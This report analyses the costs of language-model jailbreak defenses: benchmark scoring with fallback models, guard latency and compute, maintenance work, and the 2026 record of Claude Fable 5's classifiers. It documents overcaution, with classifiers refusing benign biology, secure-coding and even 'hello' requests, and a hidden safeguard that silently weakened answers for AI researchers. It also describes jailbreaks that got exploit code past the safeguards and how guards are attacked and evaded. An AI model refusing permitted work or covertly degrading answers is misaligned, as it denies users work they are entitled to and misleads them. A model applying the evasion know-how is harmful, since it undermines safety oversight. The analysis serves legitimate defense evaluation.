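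A fallback model does not always prevent a lower score. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback model, and the two percentages imply that about 32 of those tasks (16%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 working alone passed about 28 of the other 67 (42%). The flagged tasks may have been harder, so the weaker model may not account for the whole difference.

Artificial Analysis (2026) counted fallback answers toward Fable 5's score in its Intelligence Index, where Fable 5 came first with 64.9. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it answered 9%, and the combined score was 53%. Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46% on the exam. If it did as well on the flagged questions, scoring them as failures would have lowered Fable 5's result by about four points.

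The results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, are harder to interpret. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) reports overall pass rates of 22.0% for Fable 5, 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is about three of the 152 tasks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. These figures are not quite consistent with the overall rate of 22.0%. If Opus 4.8 had taken over 35% of the tasks, the combined rate would be 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% implies that it took over only about 15%. The evaluators probably counted refusals and takeovers differently.

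### Scoring only the answered questions

Testers can also leave the refused questions out. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) records refusals as a separate outcome and reports accuracy both ways. On MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions. Its accuracy was 79.7% with refusals counted as errors and 96.6% on the questions it answered.

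They conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other three models on every test once they exclude refusals, but they compare its scores on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on all the questions. Basic science made up 92% of the questions Fable 5 refused and 45% of those it answered. GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the full test. From the published counts, its accuracy on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered could be from about 95% to 99%, so Fable 5 may have been slightly better or slightly worse than GPT-5 on those questions.

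The method doesn't work when a model answers almost nothing. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Its published accuracy of 0.36% corresponds to four correct first guesses out of all the cases. Its accuracy would be 67% if only the six answers that could be scored were counted. Neither number is a useful estimate of its diagnostic skill.

*DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific work by AI agents, gives Fable 5 no overall score because the model refused every task in 12 of the 32 task families and some tasks in 4 more. The refused tasks were not significantly harder for other models, but the answered tasks may still not be a fair sample of the whole test.

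### Measuring the model or what users receive

Developers who leave the fallback off get refusals, so a score that counts refusals as failures best describes their experience. A score that includes fallback answers is closer to what users of Anthropic's apps experience, but it still depends on the mix of questions. Anthropic reports fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, while a science exam triggers far more.

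Neither score measures how much worse Opus 4.8's fallback answers were than the ones Fable 5 would have given to the same requests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable 5's additional safeguards, could provide the missing baseline, but Anthropic did not release it to the public. Some of the quality loss is intentional. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the later fallback, Opus 5, has less biological capability and so can't give a malicious user as much help. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the fallback also gets this weaker model.

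The timing of a refusal also matters in long tasks. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Without a fallback, the user loses the work already done. But scoring every task that used a fallback as a failure overstates the loss, because a task can succeed with a fallback model handling only part of it.

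Any score measured with the classifiers on can also go out of date when the company adjusts them. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported scores from before and after Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with an added cybersecurity classifier. The pass rate on software engineering tasks fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, still above Opus 4.8's 45.3%. The rate fell only 2 points on tasks that involved building connections between systems, but it fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on those that involved diagnosing faults from a running system's data. On professional-services tasks, it barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. If the classifier was the only relevant change, nearly all of the measured loss was in debugging software, even with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked requests.

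## Delay, tokens, memory and compute

A defense that leaves every answer intact can still make it arrive later and cost more to produce. The usual measures compare the system with the defense (subscript 1) to the system without it (subscript 0):

| Measure | Formula | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | T₁ − T₀ | average time until the response is complete |
| Latency ratio | T₁ / T₀ | the same times, as a ratio |
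| Added time to first token | F₁ − F₀ | average time until the first text appears |
| Added input tokens | I₁ − I₀ | tokens that all the models involved read |
| Added output tokens | O₁ − O₀ | tokens that all the models involved write |
| Peak memory overhead | M₁ − M₀ | highest use of GPU memory |
| Compute overhead | (C₁ − C₀) / C₀ | computation per request |

Someone reading a chatbot's answer as it appears mostly notices the time to first token, while a program that needs the whole answer must wait for the last token. API customers pay by the token, usually more for output than for input. They pay for all the tokens of any defense they add themselves, but if the provider runs the defense, it bears the cost and may pass it on in the price. For the operator, memory determines whether a guard fits on the same GPU as the model, and compute determines how many GPUs the service needs.

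Output tokens matter most for delay, because a model processes its input largely in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that delay and energy use rose with the number of output tokens. SmoothLLM added the most output tokens. Llama Guard mainly added input tokens, because its instructions are long.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* estimates memory from the number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, which is common, a guard with 86 million parameters needs about 0.17 GB and one with 20 billion needs about 40 GB. This estimate leaves out working memory, which grows with the length and number of requests, and it is too high for models stored in a compressed format. Wang and colleagues instead measured peak memory use and found that SmoothLLM added none, because it reuses the model that is already loaded.

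### What each kind of defense adds

Suppose a model starts its answer after 0.5 seconds and then writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second. A guard needs 0.2 seconds to judge a text. For a harmless request that gets through, the times would be:

| Defense | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Filter before generation | 0.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Check on the full output | 10.7 s | 10.7 s |
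| Check after every 25 tokens | 1.2 s | 10.7 s |
| Ten copies of the prompt, one after another | 105 s | 105 s |
| Ten copies at once | 10.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Guard that first writes 300 tokens of reasoning | 6.7 s | 16.7 s |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.5 s | 10.5 s |

A filter before generation can also run while the model starts its answer, and the system holds back the text until the filter has decided. SelfDefend works this way. In the example, the filter would finish before the first token, so the user would notice no delay. However, the model wastes some compute on requests that the filter then blocks.

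An early check also stops attacks sooner. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested guards on AI agents controlling simulated household robots. When Llama Guard read only the text of the instruction, the attacks it blocked ended after 2–6% of the undefended agent's running time. When it read the finished plan, they ended after 30–88%, because the agent had already done the planning.

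A check on the full output adds the same delay as the filter in the example, but the user sees an empty screen for more than ten seconds. A report that gave only the added delay would miss this. In practice, the added delay is usually longer too. Wang and colleagues found that the same guard model was always slower when it ran after generation than before it. A guard on the output has more text to process, and it cannot save the time spent generating an answer that it then blocks.

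Some output checks have the model write more text. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) introduces PARDEN, which asks the model to repeat its own answer. A model with safety training tends to refuse if the answer is harmful, so a program compares the two texts and blocks the answer if they differ too much. Repeating the whole answer roughly doubles the output tokens. The team therefore stopped the repetition after a fixed number of tokens and measured the AUC, the chance that the method rates a random harmful answer as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.944 after 5 tokens, 0.960 after 60 and 0.955 with the full repetition. The full repetition did slightly worse than 60 tokens because copying errors build up even in harmless answers.

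Early stopping fixes the number of added output tokens, but the model must still read the whole answer before it starts repeating. The short version also relies on example repetitions in the prompt. Without them, the AUC after 5 tokens fell to 0.757, so PARDEN partly replaces output tokens with cheaper input tokens. Mia and colleagues measured 123 seconds per request with PARDEN on Llama-3.1-8B and 14 seconds with no defense. Repeating one answer should not take nearly that long, so their implementation probably explains most of the difference.

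A check during streaming lets the user start reading early, but it can use a lot of computation if the guard rereads everything after each batch of tokens. For an answer of L tokens and batches of k tokens, the guard would read

k + 2k + … + L = L(L + k) / 2k

tokens. With 500 tokens in batches of 25, that is 5,250 tokens, plus the request each time. Storing the guard's intermediate results, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, brings the number back down to about 500.

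Running N altered copies of a prompt takes about N generations. Running them at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, and the user sees nothing until the vote. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM increased delay and energy use by more than 400%. In Mia and colleagues' tests, it raised the total response time from 72 to 825 seconds on Qwen3.5-4B and from 14 to 59 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B. These ratios, 11.4 and 4.3, differ mainly because the totals include almost nine seconds in which a separate model decides which tools to use. For the final answer alone, the ratios are 12.9 and 11.6, about what would be expected from a dozen generations in a row.

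The token counts in the same tests rose by only 29% and 25%. They probably include the answer that the system returned but not the other copies, which an API customer would also pay for.

A probe on activations adds almost no delay or computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every exchange with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of the service. Running their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models they tested as classifiers. Customers who use a model through an API generally can't add a probe themselves, because they can't access the model's activations.

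### The expected cost of a two-stage cascade

For a two-stage cascade, let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check that screens every request, c₂ the cost of the expensive check and p the share of requests escalated to it. A request that is not escalated costs c₁, and an escalated one costs c₁ + c₂. The average is

(1 − p) × c₁ + p × (c₁ + c₂) = c₁ + p × c₂.

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per request, the second uses 20, and 5% of requests are escalated to the second. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per request, a tenth of what running the second check on every request would use. If the escalated share rises to 40%, perhaps because of a wave of attacks, the average rises to 9 units. An operator who bought hardware for the usual 5% would then have far too little.

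Lowering p saves money but can let more attacks through, because the expensive check runs only on inputs that the cheap check escalates. If the cheap check escalates 95% of attacks and the expensive check catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% of all attacks.

The formula fits a real system. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' cascades, the first classifier uses a third as much compute per run as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The formula therefore attributes 77% of the total compute to the first classifier, which is the share they report.

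When the first check is a probe, c₁ is close to zero and the cost is roughly p × c₂. Kramár and colleagues' probe classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One setting made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which implies that Flash received about 2% of requests. Another setting they describe escalates 8% of requests and would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone. Both estimates assume that escalated requests are of average length. If the probe escalates long conversations more often, the cascade costs more than the formula predicts.

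Using a smaller model for part of a defense can save computation but make the defense less accurate. *Capability-Routed Guard*, a paper from August 2026, tested different models for one step of its defense, called the extractor. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the false positive rate on XSTest from 3.2% to 12% and the attack success rate from 9% to 12%.

### Guards that reason before judging

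A guard that writes out its reasoning can take longer than the model it protects takes to give a short answer. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tried to avoid this delay in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their earlier guard, ARBITER, writes the best case for a prompt being harmless, then the best case for it being harmful, then weighs the two. Its successor, LR-Guard, replaces these texts with 32 learned placeholder tokens, which it processes in one pass, without writing anything, before giving its decision. It can also write a short report that quotes the unsafe phrases, and reconstruct the reasoning as text if someone wants to inspect it.

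The team timed both guards on an H100, a data-center GPU, with one prompt at a time and with batches of 50:

| Guard and output | Time per prompt, one at a time | Time per prompt, batches of 50 | Prompts per second, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, decision only | 9,360 ms | 558 ms | 1.8 |
| ARBITER, decision and report | 9,821 ms | 664 ms | 1.5 |
| LR-Guard, decision only | 70 ms | 25 ms | 40.5 |
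| LR-Guard, decision and report | 505 ms | 61 ms | 16.4 |
| LR-Guard, with reconstructed reasoning | 2,800 ms | 145 ms | 6.9 |

LR-Guard is 133 times as fast as ARBITER when both give only a decision on one prompt at a time, but 11 times as fast when both also write the report and process prompts in batches. Writing the report takes up most of LR-Guard's 505 milliseconds. On the same test set, the two methods had nearly the same F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms (88.9 for LR-Guard and 89.1 for ARBITER).

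Processing prompts in batches reduces the operator's cost per prompt but makes users wait longer. The batch times don't show this delay because they are the total time divided by the number of prompts, which measures throughput. At 61 milliseconds per prompt, a batch of 50 takes about three seconds. If all the results arrive together, each user waits those three seconds, six times as long as with one prompt at a time.

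Reported times for other guards that reason without writing out their reasoning range from 38 to 748 milliseconds. Islam and colleagues warn against comparing these directly, because the hardware and batch sizes differ or are unreported. They prefer to compare each guard's speedup over its own baseline, which was 8.9 to 12.9 times for the other guards. But a speedup also depends on how slow the baseline was. LatentGuard-8B's time of 89 milliseconds and speedup of 8.9 times imply a baseline of about 0.8 seconds, while ARBITER took more than nine seconds on single prompts.

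A guard can also skip reasoning altogether. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples as a reasoning guard but without the written reasoning. It classifies each answer in a single pass, so it is fast enough to check text as it streams.

### Why refusals make a defense look cheap

Blocking a request saves the time, tokens and computation needed to answer it. Wang and colleagues found that some filters that run before generation had negative extra delays on attacks, meaning that the system responded faster with the filter than without it. This is a real saving when the request is an attack, but when the request is harmless, the saving comes from not doing what the user asked.

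Suppose a filter takes g seconds and blocks a share b of harmless requests, while the undefended model takes T₀ seconds to answer. If refusals take no time, the average response time is g + (1 − b) × T₀, so

extra delay = g − b × T₀.

With g = 0.2 seconds and T₀ = 10 seconds, the extra delay is negative once the filter blocks more than 2% of harmless requests. If it blocks 10%, the system seems 0.8 seconds faster, although everyone who gets an answer waits 0.2 seconds longer.

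Published measurements show the same effect. Mia and colleagues found that JBShield, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's activations, reduced the average response time on Llama-3.1-8B from 13.6 to 11.0 seconds, but the system refused 87.6% of the harmless questions. They warn that very restrictive defenses appear to have low overhead partly because they end harmless requests early. In the household-robot tests, one guard had a latency ratio of 0.96 on safe tasks, including the tasks it blocked. Every guard of its type added between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds of its own processing, so the guard can't have made the agent faster. The perplexity filter's low overhead in Zhang and colleagues' study may have the same cause, since the filter refused about 43% of the user requests they used to measure it.

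A defense can also reduce token use without saving much time. With Prompt Guard and its blanket refusals, Mia and colleagues' system used an average of 139 tokens on Qwen, compared with 2,286 without a defense, but it took 71 seconds, compared with 72. The system may have generated each answer and then discarded it, in which case the token count leaves out most of the work.

Comparing only the harmless requests that both systems answer removes this effect. Timing the guard separately also helps, but it leaves out the time the agent spends before the guard intervenes. In the household-robot tests, the checks run by AgentSpec, a guard that compares each of an agent's actions against fixed rules, took almost no time. The attacks it blocked still ran for 51–115% of the undefended agent's time, because it intervened only after the agent had planned and begun to act.

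A weak defense can look fast under attack because tests often stop once an attack succeeds, so quick successes shorten the total time. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) therefore reports the delay only for attacks that each defense stopped. This is fairer, but each defense is then timed on a different set of attacks, and the results don't show the delay for ordinary users.

### Slow cases and test conditions

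Reporting the median and 99th percentile delay gives a much better picture than reporting the average, which may match no request's actual delay. For example, a cascade might run a fast check on every request, taking 20 milliseconds, and escalate 5% of requests to a slower check that takes another 400. The average delay is then 40 milliseconds, but 95% of requests wait 20 milliseconds (the median) and 5% wait 420 (the 99th percentile). Slow cases cluster among certain users, as wrong refusals do, so a chemist could wait 420 milliseconds nearly every time.

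The type of request matters even more for agents, which may call a defense many times in one task. Self-Eval, a self-checking method, added 0.8 seconds per question on XSTest with Llama-3.1-8B. When Mia and colleagues attacked an agent through its planning, Self-Eval raised the average time from 122 seconds to 503. It stopped all of these attacks from producing a harmful final answer, but anyone who sends many such requests could tie up the operator's hardware.

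Even the speed ranking of defenses can change with the test setup. SmoothLLM was the slowest of 16 defenses on Qwen in Mia and colleagues' tests, which used two RTX A6000 workstation GPUs. In Wang and colleagues' tests on H800 data-center GPUs, it was closer to the fastest than the slowest. Running SmoothLLM's copies of each prompt in parallel could account for much of the difference.

Answer length also changes the figures. A filter that takes 0.2 seconds adds 20% to a one-second answer but 1% to a twenty-second one, so its relative delay is much smaller on a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens. The overhead of repeated copies grows roughly in proportion to answer length, so its ratio changes little. Readers therefore need the undefended response time as well as the latency ratio to estimate how long a user will wait.

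## The work of maintaining a defense, and the record of Claude Fable 5

A researcher can measure delay and compute in an afternoon. The work of keeping a defense effective only becomes visible over months, as attackers find new methods, the developer replaces the model and users complain about refusals. This maintenance burden has at least seven parts that a developer could count:

| Part | What to count | What makes it grow |
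|---|---|---|
| New training data and retraining | Examples, GPU hours and staff hours per update | New kinds of attack |
| Threshold tuning | Settings tried, harmless requests labeled | Each retraining |
| Refitting to a new model | GPU hours and staff hours per release | Model releases |
| Red-teaming and bounties | Hours of testing, payments | New models and new defenses |
| Review of appeals and reports | Cases, time per case, share upheld | Users and wrong refusals |
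| Vetting of trusted users | Applications, days to a decision, share accepted | Professions whose work the defense blocks |
| Data retention | Storage, staff access to the data, customers lost | All traffic |

Developers and researchers rarely report any of these. Some companies report red-team hours and some papers include the size of a training set, but staff time, probably the largest item, is almost always missing.

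The work needed to adapt a defense to a new model depends on the type of defense. A developer has to retrain an activation probe for every new model, because each model computes different activations. A developer can reuse a text classifier, but a more capable model may need broader rules. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, because newer models can do more scientific work and well-resourced attackers might exploit that.

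### What one retraining takes

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few attempts to measure an update to a defense. It tests how well a defense can adapt to a new kind of attack when its operator has seen only a few successful examples, or just one. The study used six attack strategies, such as hiding a request in a cipher or leading up to it over several turns. For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the known attack, aimed at various harmful goals. The most effective of the five methods compared used these imitations to retrain Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks the prompt.

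The training set had about 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts. One pass through it in batches of 32 takes about 375 steps, and the method adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so an update probably takes hours rather than days on one data-center GPU. With one known example per strategy, the method reduced the success rate of new attacks by an average of 99.6%, and that of modified versions of the strategies by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining without them, compared with about 1.3% after retraining with all 1,000 per strategy.

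Retraining could have lowered these rates just by making the guard stricter, so the team reset the threshold after each retraining to keep the refusal rate on the training data the same. Refusals of ordinary WildChat requests still rose slightly. Peng and colleagues add that the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen. Part of the good result may come from the guard adapting to WildChat, so the same update could cause more wrong refusals on other traffic.

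In another method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a text-matching pattern for every attack in the set, with up to five tries per attack. For 6,000 attacks, that is up to 30,000 model calls per update. The patterns worked well against the original strategies but much less well against modified versions.

The experiment leaves out most of the labor of maintaining a defense. It begins after someone has found a successful jailbreak, and it assumes that the operator can recognize harmful answers after sending them. The imitations sometimes failed to copy the attack, so a careful operator would also have to check them. Peng and colleagues do not report staff hours or spending. They say fast patching suits misuse that takes many exchanges to do damage, but warn that it may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm.

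### Fable 5's safeguards from June to November

Claude Fable 5 is an unusually well-documented case of a deployed defense that kept changing. The main changes, with their effects as Anthropic described them, were:

| Date (2026) | Change | Effect on attacks | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad classifiers | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions |
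| June 10 | Decision to make hidden limits on AI development visible | No figure | Possibly more false positives, no figure |
| July 1 | Return after a suspension, with a new cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% of uses of one technique blocked | More flags on routine coding, no figure |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | No figure | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| November | Fable 5.2 | "As robust" as before, no figure | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

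Anthropic did not publish figures for both security and the effect on users for any change it made after launch. It gave a figure for the security gain when it tightened the classifiers and for the relief to users when it loosened them.

Little of the work behind these changes is public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It did not give the starting number, so the increase could be ten people or a hundred. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports a combined total of thousands of hours of red-teaming by governments, outside organizations and Anthropic's own teams, but does not give the cost.

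### The case for a strict launch

Anthropic defends the broad classifiers by comparing them with a delayed release. A precise biology classifier needs rules, training data and tests for many borderline topics, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for much more progress would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A broad classifier is quicker to build because it doesn't have to distinguish vaccine research from weapons research. Using one meant that people in other fields got the new model at once. Biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, which was already available, so they were hardly worse off than they would have been during a delay.

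The estimate is plausible. The narrower classifier arrived 59 days after launch, although that included a suspension of nearly three weeks. The choice also fits Peng and colleagues' warning about fast patching, because Anthropic feared that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and a later patch could not undo it.

Users mainly objected that the classifiers were imprecise. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo told TechCrunch that asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the fallback, and suspected that the system reacted to keywords (The Context, 2026). In July, Anthropic listed secure coding and debugging among the benign uses it did not intend to block, so by its own rules such blocks were mistakes or part of the safety margin. Osmani thought the classifiers' purpose was reasonable, but got Opus instead of Fable 5 when asking for a statistics calculator for clinical-trial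 data.

In The Register's article *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, complained that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, even when the only input was "hello!". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory and files. Text that the user did not type may therefore cause some of these switches, though Famulare said that no files were in use.

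These reports show that such errors happened but not how often. The only overall rate is Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that a session can be a short chat or an agent's run of several hours with hundreds of steps. Suppose 5% of five-request chats trigger a fallback and every request carries the same independent risk. That risk is about 1%, and an agent making 200 requests would trigger at least one fallback in 87% of its runs. In practice, flags cluster by topic, so an agent working on an ordinary website would have a much lower rate, and one working on network security might have a higher one.

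The 5% figure also combines correct fallbacks, such as blocking an attacker's session, with mistaken ones, such as blocking a student's. Anthropic did not say how many of the fallbacks were mistakes.

### Hidden limits on AI research

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened answers without notifying the user. It applied when the system detected work on the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the system card, Anthropic's technical document on the model, which lists the possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's activations and making small changes to its parameters.

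Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could be large. If 0.1% of organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the interventions, about 30% of their traffic would get weakened answers. AI developers probably send more traffic than the average organization, which would lower that percentage.

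Measuring over-refusal would not detect this safeguard, because the model still answers. The only sign would be lower-quality answers, which users could easily blame on the model or their own prompts.

Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the limits in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that the limits would also hold back people who develop AI for medicine. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but found the safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

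The day after launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation. An attacker who sees a notice learns that the last attempt failed and can adjust the next one, so a visible safeguard has to withstand probing. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which Anthropic said allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives. The explanation makes sense, but Anthropic gave no rate for the visible version to compare with the earlier 0.03%. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic stop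 restricting this kind of work altogether.

### The suspension and the July classifier

On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

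During the suspension, Fable 5 could not answer any requests, harmless or harmful. An over-refusal rate covers only requests that reach a running system, so it would not include this loss. It is debatable whether the loss should be attributed to the defense or to the government's response. Anthropic disagreed with the order and argued that the finding was narrow. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration.

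Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behavior, working with the government over about two weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but did not say how many cases it tested or how much their wording varied. The figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks other attacks. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

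The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often. Suppose users send 1,000,000 harmless coding requests for every 100 that use the technique. The classifier would stop at least 99 of the 100. If it also flagged an additional 0.1% of the harmless requests, 1,000 more would go to a weaker model. An additional 1% would mean 10,000 more. In Mercor's before-and-after tests, the pass rate on software engineering tasks fell by about 10 points. This suggests substantial harm to legitimate work, but the tests measured success on difficult tasks, not the share of requests flagged.

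By Anthropic's account, the benefit was small because the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. Its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July, supports this. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and takes into account how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that gives no capability beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would probably be at or near that level, but it led to a suspension, a retraining and more wrong flags. A severity scale could reduce this kind of maintenance by helping companies and governments agree on which findings need an urgent patch.

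Handling jailbreak reports also became ongoing work. Anthropic opened a program on the platform HackerOne for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four or five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. Anthropic did not publish the team's size or the number of reports.

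### The biology update of August 7

The biology update took much more than the few hours of training in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which requests the classifier should flag, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Most of this work is human judgment about borderline topics, so faster hardware would not shorten it.

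In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. That reduction is relative to the earlier number of biology fallbacks, so it does not show what share of biology questions Fable 5 still declined. The effect on all users depends on how common biology fallbacks had been. If 5% of sessions had fallbacks and half of those were biology-related, the overall rate would have fallen to about 2.9%. If only a tenth were biology-related, it would have fallen to about 4.6%.

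The update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that the overblocking had become a running joke and that some users had reported sessions stopping mid-task. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, which by then went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

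Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the topics the classifier is supposed to cover. Those topics include dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends. If the classifier flags a toxicologist's harmless question, Anthropic can therefore count the flag as correct, although it is a false positive under the usual definition. The false positive rate could be low by Anthropic's definition even if the classifier flagged a very large share of professional biologists' harmless questions.

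On security, Anthropic said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without catch rates from before and after the update, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from letting more through.

The update came to Anthropic's own apps and platform on August 6, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. In the meantime, the same question to the same model could get different results on different companies' services.

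### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before Fable 5 had written any output, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. By September, it had begun charging for such requests when they were blocked by the biology, distillation or AI-development classifier. (Distillation is using a model's answers to train a competing model.) Requests blocked in other categories, including cybersecurity, remained free.

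Anthropic says it charges because doing so makes coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and because these three categories have its lowest false positive rates. It does not publish the rates, and the biology rate presumably excludes harmless dual-use research.

The charge probably depends on the length of the request, which makes it a blunt deterrent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 kept the base price of $10 per million input tokens. At that price, 1,000 probes of 500 tokens each would cost an attacker $5. A biologist would pay the same $5 for one blocked request containing 500,000 tokens of data, before any discount for text the system had already stored. The charge matters more to attackers who send millions of probes or use very long prompts.

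If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and for the output up to that point. The customer also pays for the fallback model's answer, at that model's rates. Anthropic gives a credit because the fallback model cannot reuse Fable 5's stored work on the earlier conversation, but the customer still pays for the blocked request. A report that covers only the operator's computing costs would miss these charges, although a customer could find them on a bill.

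### Verification programs and data retention

Improving a classifier cannot fix some wrong refusals. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems, may send the same request as a criminal, with the only difference being who is asking and whether they have permission. Anthropic therefore decided to block penetration testing and exploit development in Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit them to known users.

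Anthropic's answer is to vet users. Mythos 5 went first to selected partners in Project Glasswing, which gives cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure early access. By November, organizations could apply for the Mythos models through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Enterprise customers could also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a code-scanning tool, without joining the cyber program.

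Vetting can reduce wrong refusals for approved users while leaving the classifier strict for everyone else. It also creates work for applicants and reviewers, and an attacker could get approved or steal an approved account. Weighing the benefits against these drawbacks requires the number of applications, the share accepted and the waiting time. Anthropic's announcements of the programs describe who may benefit but omit these figures.

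Data retention affects even customers whose requests never trigger a classifier. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, and customers cannot opt out. It says it will not train new Claude models on the data, that it logs all staff access, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

Staff can use the stored data for the rest of the maintenance work, which includes looking for attacks spread over many requests, studying new jailbreaks and finding wrong flags. Peng and colleagues' method also depends on some record of past exchanges, because an operator has to see a successful attack to learn from it.

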